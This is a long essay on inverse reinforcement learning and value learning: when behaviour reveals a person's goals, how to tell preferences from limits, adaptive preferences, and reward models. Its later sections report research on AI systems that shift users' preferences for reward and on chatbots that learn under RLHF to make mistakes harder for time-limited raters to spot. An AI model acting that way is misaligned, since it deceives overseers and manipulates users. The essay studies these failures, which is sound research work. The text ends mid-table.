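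If she had taken the low cup despite the stool, the probability of H2 would have fallen to about 8%. That result would be harder to interpret, because she might have taken the low cup to avoid climbing. If getting onto the stool reduces her reward by 2 units, she will take the low cup 73% of the time even though she prefers the high one.

The calculation assumes that the stool changes what she can reach but not what she likes, and that the Boltzmann model describes how she chooses. Without some assumption about her planner, Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate accounts would fit her behaviour no matter how many kitchens she was observed in. The results below therefore assume the planner is known.

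### What a second environment adds

Even an observer who knows the planner cannot recover the whole reward from one environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what stays open. They assume the maximum causal entropy planner. If λ is the weight on its bonus for varied behaviour and π is the observed policy, the rewards that explain the policy are

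r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v assigns any number to each state. Every choice of v gives a reward function that fits perfectly, and v is then the value function that goes with it. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free.

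In practical terms, behaviour shows how much better one action is than another overall, but not how much of the benefit comes immediately and how much comes later. The woman who walks to the café through the park on 88% of days values that route 2 units more than the road. She may want to save ten minutes of walking, or she may enjoy the park and not care how long she walks. Suppose the council digs up the path, so that the walk through the park takes as long as the road:

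| What she cares about | Days through the park before | Days through the park after |
|---|---|---|
| Saving time | 88% | 50% |
| Being in the park | 88% | 88% |

Cao and colleagues prove that if an observer sees behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, at most one reward function can explain both sets of behaviour, up to a harmless added constant.

Changing the situation can also expose a false assumption, because there may be no reward function that fits the behaviour both before and after the change. Suppose an observer wrongly believes that the person in the kitchen can reach both shelves even without the stool. He sees her take only low cups without the stool and mostly high cups with it. No single preference between the cups explains both, so he learns that one of his assumptions is false, although not which one. He could not have learned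 this by watching her take more low cups without the stool.

### The rank condition

Cao and colleagues define "sufficiently different" in a way that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. Let P₁ₐ be the table of transition probabilities for action a in the first environment, with one row and one column for each state, and let P₂ₐ be the same table for the second. Place I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side, where I is the identity matrix, and stack these pairs on top of one another for all the actions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

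rank of the stacked matrix = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of columns that are not combinations of the others. Each column stands for one unknown, the value of one state in one environment, so there are 2|S| unknowns. The condition requires the two policies to settle all of them except the harmless constant.

For example, suppose the woman is always either at home or at the café, and can stay where she is or take the bus to the other place. In the first environment the bus always comes. In the second it comes half the time, and otherwise she stays put. With a discount factor of 0.9 in both, the stacked matrix is:

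| | Home, first | Café, first | Home, second | Café, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stay at the café | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bus from home | 1 | −0.9 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| Bus from the café | −0.9 | 1 | −0.45 | 0.55 |

The last column equals the first plus the second minus the third, and the first three are independent. The rank is therefore 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1, and the two environments together are enough to determine her reward. If the bus were equally reliable in both, the last two columns would repeat the first two and the rank would be only 2.

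Watching a patient person and an impatient one with the same tastes can also be enough, even in a single environment, if their actions lead to sufficiently different places. Rolland and colleagues found that the main condition held in all 100 randomly generated problems they checked, each with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held in a grid of 100 squares where the agent moved at random 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other.

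These results require the observer to know the dynamics of both environments, including what the agent can do in each. Two kitchens could satisfy the rank condition because their doors and tables are in different places, even though the high shelf is out of the agent's reach in both. An observer who assumed that the agent could reach the shelf would still get her taste in cups wrong. The change of environment has to affect the limit, so somebody must first suspect that the limit exists.

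### Rewards that no experiment reveals

Some parts of a reward stay hidden however many environments an observer tries. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem that contains an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. If the woman likes sunshine for its own sake, none of her actions can show it, because she gets the same amount of sunshine whatever she does.

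This ignorance does no harm in an environment where she still cannot affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask only whether every reward function that fits the observed environments also produces optimal behaviour in a particular new one. This holds exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would teach the observer nothing more about the reward. They tested this in a grid where wind pushed the agent about. Watching four experts, each under a different mix of winds, was enough to produce optimal behaviour under other mixes, although the reward remained ambiguous.

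The observer can also narrow down the reward by assuming its form in advance. In a standard economic model of a firm that invests under random changes in productivity, the general condition required a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could recover the weights exactly.

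### Environments that are too similar

A rank condition is either true or false, so it doesn't account for the limited data that real observers have. In the bus example, the rank is still 3 even if the bus fails only one time in a hundred. The woman would then behave almost identically in the two environments, so an observer with a few weeks of records could not detect the difference. Cao and colleagues mention this problem in a remark.

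Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of how bad the result can be. An agent moves between two states and earns 1 unit whenever it is in the second. In one environment, its actions have no effect on where it goes next. In the other, one action in one state has a very slight effect. The rank condition holds, but the exact opposite of the true reward fits the behaviour in both environments almost perfectly, because an agent with no control behaves the same way whatever its reward. When they used this opposite reward in a third environment, where actions did matter, it led to a loss of about 4.8 units, compared with the total of 10 that an agent would get, after discounting, by earning 1 unit at every step.

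They replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of the angle between environments. If the angle between two environments is large enough, and the learned reward makes the experts in both close enough to optimal, the reward is guaranteed to work nearly as well as the true one under any dynamics. With one expert, the guarantee covers only small changes in the dynamics. A stool that raised the person's reach by a centimetre would change the environment too little to be useful.

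### Choosing what to change

An observer who can arrange the environment can create an informative change instead of waiting for one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also place a smaller value on a square y that lies on the way. The observer can distinguish between these possibilities by moving the walls so that y is close and x is far away.

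They first consider an experimenter with complete control over the dynamics, who watches an agent that always chooses optimally and whose reward depends only on the state. The method is a series of choices:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between the two in each pair. Repeat with the winners until one state, the best, remains, and find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α.
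3. If the agent prefers the gamble, raise α for that state. Otherwise lower it. The value of the state lies where the agent is indifferent.

Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven gambles can locate a state's value to within 1% of the distance between the worst and best values. The experimenter can also test every state in the same experiment, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. With 100 states and an error of 1%, about 20 experiments are needed.

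Nobody has this much control over a person's surroundings, so Amin and Singh also study an experimenter who can only put up walls. Their greedy method considers several possible mazes, works out how many of the remaining reward functions each would rule out in the worst case, and picks the maze that would rule out the most. They tested it on a simulated agent in a grid of 100 squares, one worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The table shows the largest error in the value of any square:

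| How the experimenter chose mazes | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One maze only, best result | more than 5 |
| 25 mazes at random, better of two methods | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes by the greedy method | 0.27 |

The greedy method reached the accuracy of the random ones after 16 mazes. However, the agent was always perfectly rational, and in these tests the experimenter saw what it would do in every square, not just along the path it took. With a person, the experimenter would have to use some of the experiments to check how she chooses.

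### Limiting the number of surprises

Often the learner cannot choose its tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a machine that works for the same person on a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as parking a car in a given space. The machine has to learn the person's general concerns, such as courtesy to other drivers, which apply to every task. A machine that optimised only the known reward for parking might park in the right space but block in the car next to it.

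For each task, the machine proposes a policy. If it falls short of the best policy by more than ε, the person objects and demonstrates what she would have done. The machine keeps a region of possible reward functions and acts on the one at its centre. When the person objects, the machine learns that her behaviour scores higher than its own under her true reward, though not under the one at the centre. It can then discard about half of the region. The region shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each mistake, but it can never lose the reward functions closest to the true one, so the mistakes have to stop. Their total is at most

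2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

where d is the number of unknown reward values. This holds for any sequence of tasks, even one that an adversary has chosen. For ten unknowns and an ε of 0.1, it comes to about 1,065 mistakes. Amin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε) in the worst case, so the bound could probably be lower, but not by an unlimited amount. If the machine can choose the tasks, it needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states.

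The bound limits how many mistakes the machine makes, but not when it makes them or how serious they are. If the same task comes up for years, the machine learns to do it well but learns nothing about the person's other concerns. An unfamiliar task may then cause a mistake, however late it comes. The bound also grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε² when Amin and colleagues replace complete policies with single demonstrations.

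Limits on the person create a further problem, because the method treats her demonstration as the best behaviour possible in the task. Suppose a robot that can reach both shelves brings the low cup and the person objects. Without a stool, she can only demonstrate taking a low cup. The robot may then discard the half of the region that contains her true reward, and the guarantee no longer applies.

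### Rewards that do not depend on the dynamics

A designer who has only one environment to learn from can restrict the form of the reward instead. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced a method called AIRL that does this. It aims to remove potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. This added term is harmless if the learner recalculates it for each new environment, but not if the learner has recorded its values as rewards for particular actions.

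Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left into a corridor that leads to a charger, or right into a dead end. Charging is worth 10 and nothing else is worth anything. Ignore discounting, and let Φ be 10 at the junction and in the charger's corridor and 0 elsewhere:

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left at the junction | 0 | 0 + 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Turn right at the junction | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |
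| Go from the corridor to the charger | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

Both rewards send the robot left. Suppose builders swap the two passages, so that a right turn leads to the charger. Under the true reward, the robot would turn right. The recorded shaped reward still includes a penalty of 10 for turning right, because that turn used to lead to the dead end, and nothing offsets the penalty. Under this reward, the robot would go left into the dead end.

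AIRL trains two components against each other. A policy tries to behave like the demonstrator, and a classifier estimates the probability that a given step came from the demonstrator and not from the policy:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Training alternates between fitting g and h in the classifier and updating the policy to fool the classifier. When training succeeds, f equals the demonstrator's advantage function, which would be a poor reward in a new environment. But g depends only on the current state, so it cannot include the value of what an action leads to. The shaping term h can account for that value, which leaves g as an estimate of the reward.

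Fu and colleagues prove that g then equals the true reward plus a constant, under conditions that *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out in full. The true reward must depend only on the state, the discount factor must be above zero, and an action taken in a given state must always have the same outcome. The environment must also be *decomposable*. Two states are linked if a single state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of these links must connect all states. A chess piece that must move one square up, down or sideways each turn breaks this condition because it always alternates between black and white squares, so we cannot tell from its behaviour whether it prefers black. Allowing it to stay put would fix this.

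### The ant with disabled legs

Fu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". They learned a reward from demonstrations by an ant that ran forwards on four healthy legs. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy with the learned reward. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Source of the new policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
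| Training on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on an earlier adversarial method's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| The same earlier method, with rewards for states and actions | −44.8 |
| Copying the healthy ant's policy | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. The other methods did not get it to move forward at all. With AIRL's reward, the ant scored only about 41% of what it scored with the true reward.

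A state-only reward cannot express a dislike of effort or of a particular movement. On another simulated robot, in its original environment, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with an unrestricted one. The ant experiment removed abilities, whereas a machine that learns from people will often have abilities they lack.

A state-only reward does not prevent the mistake in the kitchen either. "Holding the high cup" is a state, and a learner whose model allows the person to reach it at any time will give it a low value. AIRL avoids this only if the policy it trains faces the same limits as the demonstrator. If a robot with a long arm practises in its own body, it will sometimes hold the high cup, which the person never does, so the classifier will lower the reward for that state.

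Later work found gaps in the conditions. Fu and colleagues also state one of their theorems for random dynamics, where linked states are not enough. If every action leads to every state with equal probability, all the states are linked, but the agent's choices have no effect and so provide no information about its reward. A condition that Rolland and colleagues attribute to Cao and colleagues excludes this case by requiring different actions to lead to sufficiently different states.

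*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes environments that are decomposable but in which AIRL does not recover the reward up to a constant. It proposes the condition rank(P − I) = |S| − 1 instead, where P is the matrix of transitions between states. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this condition holds naturally when the number of states is very large. But the condition concerns how states follow one another, not how much the agent's actions matter, so on its own it would not exclude the example in which the actions have no effect.

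### Asking what she would do

Experimenters cannot lift some limits. An observer cannot give the woman a better knee, but can ask whether she would walk through the park if she had one. Economists have long used questions to find out what people value. Amin and colleagues deliberately avoid questions and rely on behaviour alone, although the way they narrow down each value step by step resembles the economists' technique.

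How much an answer is worth depends on how often such answers are right. Suppose the observer in the kitchen has no stool and asks the person which cup she would take if she could reach both, and she says the high one. Starting again from a 23% probability for H2:

| How often such answers are right | Probability of H2 afterwards |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 80% | 54% |
| 94% | 82% |

Her answer would have to be about 94% reliable to provide as much evidence as one choice with the stool. Asking again would not help much if she had misjudged herself, since she would probably make the same mistake each time.

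There are reasons to expect less than 94% in many cases. Economists often find that people say they would pay more for something than they do pay when the money is real. This is evidence against taking hypothetical answers at face value, but it does not measure how well people predict what they would do without a particular limit. They may predict well if they have lived without the limit, as when an injury stops them reaching a shelf they used to reach, and badly if they have always had it.

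Questions about beliefs are a special case because asking can remove the limit. If a woman thinks the park gate is locked and an observer asks what she would do now that the council has opened it, she learns from the question that it is open. The observer can then watch where she walks the next morning instead of relying on her answer.

The observer can also ask her about the limit itself, for example "Can you reach that shelf?" The question is about the present, and he can check her answer with a tape measure. If she says no, he knows to disregard the 20 low cups and find a stool.

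## Which limits belong to the goal

An observer can use a tape measure to check whether the person in the kitchen can reach the high shelf. It is harder to know what to measure when the woman on her way to the café avoids the park because its steps hurt her knee. The observer must decide whether the pain is a limit or part of her objective before they can tell whether her detour is a feasibility-driven adaptation. Even if there is a fact about what she would do after any particular change, there may be no fact about which change reveals her objective.

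### Effort and pain

Suppose the walk through the park is worth 4 to her and the road 2, as before, but the pain of climbing the steps subtracts 3 from the park's value. The park is then worth only 1, so she goes by road. If a surgeon repaired her knee, she would go through the park, so the detour is an adaptation to a limit of her body. But if the observer treats her body as fixed, there is no limit to remove, because she can climb the steps and prefers the road.

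The economist Bryan Caplan would classify the detour as a preference. *The Economics of Szasz* (Caplan, 2006) proposes a "Gun-to-the-Head Test" for whether someone was able to act differently. They were if a change in incentives alone would change what they do. A payment of slightly more than 1 unit would get the woman to climb the steps, but no payment would help the person in the kitchen reach the high shelf. An observer can use this test to identify which options belong in the choice set, without any view about what people ought to want. Watching the woman on ordinary days would not identify those options, because a strong enough dislike of the steps looks the same as being unable to climb them.

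Caplan uses the test to argue that most mental illnesses are unusual preferences, while physical diseases reduce what a person can do. He treats alcoholism, for example, as a strong preference for alcohol, and cites evidence that many heavy users of alcohol and drugs will stop for a moderate payment.

In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replies that the distinction between preferences and constraints breaks down for anything complicated. He compares Alice, who has depression and an attention disorder, with Bob, an executive who has the flu. Both call in sick, struggle to concentrate and lie in bed, and Alexander finds it plausible that depression and flu produce this behaviour through the same immune signals. Yet Caplan would call Alice's problem a preference and Bob's a constraint. Caplan's test doesn't clearly separate them, since most people with flu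 could probably get out of bed at gunpoint. Alexander also asks about someone who goes to work after an hour's sleep. One could say she lacks the energy to work well, or that she now values a nap more than her work.

Some of this dispute is about different counterfactuals, each of which evidence could settle. An experimenter could find out how much the woman would have to be paid to climb the steps, and a doctor could find out where she walks once her knee is better. Whether the pain should count as part of her objective depends partly on who will act on the answer. A robot that fetches her coffee won't feel the pain, so it should leave it out, but an app that plans her walks should include it. A learner could serve both purposes by recording how much a person dislikes the effort separately from how much they value the outcome, as people seem to do when they judge each other's efforts.

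A person's own attitude to a limit is also evidence of whether it belongs to the goal. Alexander says that about 95% of psychiatric outpatients choose to go, and that his own patients come because they are tired of what their illnesses prevent them from doing. Caplan suspects that alcoholics express regret partly to avoid blame. Alexander finds this hard to believe of a man who goes to support meetings three times a week for three years and then relapses once. A reward function that included this man's craving as an ordinary taste would leave out his wish to be rid of it.

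### Rules

Suppose a driver who would like to go faster keeps to 50 km/h on a road with speed cameras. She may fear a fine, respect the law or care about safety. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would record higher speeds as forbidden in all three cases. Changes to the road could reveal her motive:

| Why she keeps to 50 | The cameras go | The legal limit rises to 70 | Barriers make 70 as safe as 50 |
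|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a fine | Speeds up | Speeds up | Stays at 50 |
| Respect for the law | Stays at 50 | Speeds up | Stays at 50 |
| Concern for safety | Stays at 50 | Stays at 50 | Speeds up |

If the observer counts only the cameras as a limit, only the first driver has adapted to one. If he also counts the law, the second driver has adapted too. If he counts the danger of the road as well, so has the third driver, and her objective is to arrive quickly without hurting anyone. An observer who counts enough things as limits can describe almost anything a person does as an adaptation.

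A machine that treated the speed limit as an external obstacle would speed up as soon as the cameras were removed. That would match what the first driver wants, but not what the other two want. Evidence could show which driver the machine had learned from, although many real drivers probably have all three motives.

Even then, the machine should not necessarily share her motive. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected. On this view, a machine that drives should keep to the speed limit even if it learned from someone who only feared fines, because pedestrians need the protection either way. The case for following the individual is stronger when a rule protects nobody. If the woman stays out of the park before nine only to avoid a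 fine, and the council stops enforcing the bylaw because it serves no purpose, a machine that still sent her by road would waste her time.

### Sour grapes

A limit can also change what a person wants. In 1982 the political theorist Jon Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if the process that shaped those wants had already pre-empted the choice. His essay, *Sour grapes*, takes its name from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) describes adaptive preference formation as an unconscious change of preferences in response to the available options. The fox's preference changes because he believes he can't have the grapes, not because of how they taste.

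Suppose the same thing has happened to the person in the kitchen. She once wanted the high cup, but after years of being unable to reach it she has come to prefer the low one. When someone lends her a stool, she still takes the low cup. The experiment correctly shows what she wants now, but her choice counts as an adaptation if the observer holds her earlier objective fixed, and not if he holds her current one fixed.

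Elster does not object to every preference that fits a person's circumstances. Someone who can no longer go hill-walking because of a bad knee might deliberately take up swimming and learn to love it. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it can be good for a person's autonomy. Colburn agrees, but finds that Elster has no satisfactory way to tell it apart from sour grapes. Character planning is conscious and sour grapes is not, but that can't be enough to separate them, because hunger also arises unconsciously and nobody thinks it makes us less autonomous. Asking whether the preference fits the person's wishes about what to want doesn't help either. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a woman brought up to obey her husband, who does not want to wash the dishes but wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. Her reluctance seems more truly her own than her wish to lose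 it.

Colburn's solution is that an adaptive preference has an explanation that the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox presumably couldn't keep thinking the grapes were sour if he realised that he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. An experiment could therefore test whether someone keeps a preference after learning how she may have acquired it. Elster also notes that sour grapes usually involves devaluing what is out of reach, often more than necessary, whereas character planning usually involves valuing what is available more highly. These signs would help, but there is still no general model. *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes* finds that existing formal theories of preference change do not adequately capture adaptive preferences.

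### Deprivation and paternalism

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum apply this idea to people who have very little. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, point out that someone living under severe oppression may lack the courage to desire freedom, or have too little experience of it, even though it could still be valuable to her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the related example of very sick people who sincerely believe their health is fine.

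Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women were paid less than men for heavier work and could not be promoted. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this, so a government that relied on their contentment would have seen nothing to fix. After a government programme encouraged them to question their conditions, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

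Critics call this approach paternalistic and ask what right outsiders have to tell these women what they should want. If outsiders are allowed to discount preferences they think injustice has deformed, they have an excuse to override people they disagree with. They may also misread what the women want. Jayamma may have wanted equal pay all along and kept quiet because complaining was useless. In that case only her behaviour had adapted, and a policy of satisfying her actual preferences would have raised her wages. An employer could find out by offering her equal pay and seeing whether she welcomed it.

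Nussbaum takes the charge seriously and looks for a position between counting all existing preferences equally, out of respect for people's choices, and ignoring preferences in favour of an independent account of what is good. She partly answers the critics by arguing that policy should aim at capability, meaning what people are really able to do and be, and leave them free not to use it. In the kitchen, the helper would provide a stool and let the person take whichever cup she liked, without needing to know whether her taste for the low cup was adapted. But nobody can provide every option, and Nussbaum acknowledges that her list of central capabilities depends on a view of what matters in a human life.

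She also observes that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes and would not choose to go back. This is evidence that the programme helped them, but manipulation can produce the same kind of approval.

### Preferences that a machine can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob never wants to see them. If the system showed him some anyway, he would become a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see them, and he would not choose to return to his earlier preferences.

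To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process. The reward function becomes R_θ, where θ stands for everything that affects how the person evaluates events, including his preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

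Showing Bob a conspiracy theory is worth −100 by his original reward function and 100 by his later one. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. A system that maximises the total of his satisfaction at each moment loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every step after that, so it comes out ahead by the third. Recommender systems that learn from clicks have roughly this objective. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the person can change once and never change back. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead always has an incentive to change the person. In the kitchen, such a system might persuade the person that the low cup is better instead of fetching her the high one.

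A designer might try to prevent this by using only the person's original reward function. Carroll and colleagues reply with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that served his original ambition would turn him into a poet and keep him one, however miserable he was. They compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

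| What the system maximises | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Reward as the person judges it at each moment | Changing the person can pay off |
| Reward as the person judges it at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Reward by the person's original standards | Locks those standards in, and may still change the person |
| Reward by the standards the person would have had without the system | Cannot help the person improve on them, and may still change the person |
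| Reward at each moment, without altering how the person's standards develop | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Immediate reward only | Makes the system less capable, and may still change the person |
| Reward by one set of standards that the designer thinks correct | Somebody has to choose them |
| A result at least as good as inaction by every standard the person could come to have | Inaction may be the only option |

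Deprivation is a particular problem for the fourth rule. Without the government programme, the women in Andhra Pradesh would probably have kept accepting dirty water, so a system that used their existing standards would have placed little value on helping them. The last rule would allow the programme only if it was at least as good as doing nothing by the women's earlier standards too.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that we can judge the influence differently when the story changes but the numbers stay the same. If Bob dreaded exercise but would come to love it, many people would want the system to encourage him. Better data could show how Bob would change and what he would think at each stage, but the numbers alone do not determine whether the system should serve Bob as he is before the change or after it. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often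 manage to help each other acceptably without having resolved this question.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Some researchers conclude that alignment should not aim at preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so a system that satisfies the preferences they express may have respected their wishes or shaped them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws on Sen and Nussbaum to argue, similarly, that an AI system could follow a person's stated objective while gradually reducing her ability to revise it. The paper gives more weight to commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and still open to change. Researchers could test some of this, for instance by checking whether people who rely on such a system still change their minds when they receive new information.

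Another proposal is to agree on some principles before deployment instead of learning everything from behaviour. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of consistency. If the woman prefers the park to the road and the road to the canal, a system can infer, without asking her, that she prefers the park to the canal. This avoids the mistake of learning from a contradictory answer, but it would not detect an adapted preference, because someone who has come to accept an unfair wage may accept it consistently.

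Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a reward function leaves out. Jayamma's choices show only that she accepted her wage. If she accepted it because she thought it could never change, an assistant with that information could detect when her reason no longer applied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to follow an agreed standard of what a good assistant does, rather than simply satisfy its user's preferences as fully as possible.

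A defender of preferences could answer that these standards must also rest on somebody's judgments, and that the people who negotiate them may have adapted to their circumstances too. For example, the women in Andhra Pradesh might not have asked for clean water before the government programme.

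## What goes wrong when a system pursues the inferred goal

### Two opposite errors

A system that acts on an inferred goal will preserve a restriction that nobody wants if it mistakes a person's limit for a preference. It can also make the opposite mistake, treating a value as a limit and removing a restraint that people meant to keep.

Consider a manager who fills one job a month. About 300 people apply each time, but she reads only 20 applications, chosen at random, because she has no time for more. She also never looks at applicants' private social media accounts, because she thinks that would be wrong. Her computer records which files she opens but not why. A system that learned from these records then takes over the hiring, and it can read everything in a few minutes:

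| Her habit | Her reason | The learner's mistake | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 20 of 300 applications | No time | Takes it for a preference | Ignores 280 applicants |
| Leaves private accounts alone | Thinks it wrong to look | Puts it down to lack of time | Searches everyone's accounts |

An ordinary IRL algorithm that assumes she could have opened any file would treat both habits as preferences, which is correct for the private accounts but not for the applications. A constraint-learning algorithm given that she wanted the best candidate would treat both habits as prohibitions. Somebody would then have to decide which prohibitions apply to a machine with more time, and anyone who attributed both habits to her workload would lift both prohibitions.

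Neither error is visible while the system has the same limits as the manager. An assistant with no more time than she has would read about 20 applications and leave the private accounts alone under either explanation, so a test against her past decisions would find no mistake. If a system with more time searched 300 people's accounts, it would probably draw complaints, though only after the harm was done. If it ignored 280 applicants, that would look normal, and the manager may never learn that she could have hired someone better. Copying her behaviour would not help, because the best policy for an expert may not suit an agent with different dynamics, a different body or different capabilities, as Gammelli and colleagues point out.

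### Rewards that fail when reused

Few experiments isolate these two errors, but several show a learned reward working where the algorithm learned it and failing elsewhere. In an early example, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a reward function to predict the true reward from an expert's behaviour. The learned and true rewards matched closely in the original environment. In a second environment they gave quite different values, yet agents trained on either one did almost equally well. That success was partly luck. In a third environment, which contained an object that destroyed the goal, the learned reward would have sent the agent straight to that object, for a true reward of zero.

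McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, showed that a learned reward can fail even if the environment stays the same. When an algorithm learns a reward from comparisons between clips, the clips usually come from an agent that is training on the reward at the same time. The algorithm updates the reward to fit the comparisons, the agent improves, and the cycle repeats. Researchers tend to judge the reward by how well this agent performs. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward and trained new agents on it from scratch.

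In one test, McKinney and colleagues used a simulated two-legged runner and simulated comparisons. They varied how long the original agent practised, up to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of practice, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each. More practice made the original agent better and the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that an agent with a lot of practice soon runs well nearly all the time, so the comparisons contain little about how a clumsy beginner should improve. Human demonstrations could have the same gap, because a skilled person rarely gets into the situations that a machine with a different body will encounter first.

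In another test, an agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. It spent little time in the outer room, so the comparisons contained almost no information about that room, and the learned reward sometimes gave parts of it a high value by accident. Some new agents went there and earned almost none of the original reward.

More recent methods do better on this kind of test, though not always. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a learned correction to a flawed reward, and repeats McKinney's check with new agents and longer training. The repaired rewards mostly still worked, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when the new agent trained for much longer than the agent used in the repair. The paper recommends training both for the same number of steps. This is sensible for reproducing a result, but it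 means that a reward may be reliable only for a learner that optimises it no harder than the original did, and a more capable system would optimise it harder.

Researchers working on transfer try to prepare for the new setting in advance. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a car that learns from drivers on a test track and then has to drive in a city, and argues for taking the city into account while learning from the track. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the settings in which to watch the expert and prove guarantees for any new dynamics. These methods address the change of environment, but they would not reveal that the manager read only 20 applications for lack of time unless one of the settings gave her more time.

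### What raters have time to notice

Developers commonly train chatbots on a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people will rate an answer. A rater may have a few minutes to judge a long answer about a document she has not read in full, so the reward model learns what looks right to her under those limits.

Suppose a chatbot answers half of a set of hard questions correctly. Raters approve every correct answer and miss 40% of the mistakes, so they approve 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of all answers. Training could raise approval to 85% by raising accuracy to 75%. It could also leave accuracy at 50% and make the mistakes harder to spot, so that raters miss 70% of them. A reward model fitted to the raters' approval would score the two chatbots the same.

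When a rater approves a mistake that she would have caught with another hour, her approval is an adaptation to limited time. A reward model that scores the answer highly has learned the effect of that limit as if it were part of her goal. The error stays hidden as long as the people who check the chatbot are as rushed as the people who trained it. A stronger chatbot may make the problem worse, because it can produce convincing mistakes that a weaker one could not.

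Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and ten students ten minutes to judge each computer program. They compared the verdicts on answers with those of people who had no time limit, and the verdicts on programs with the results of a full set of tests. For the passages, they trained one model on a task-specific reward and another on general preferences from a public website. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

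| Task and reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
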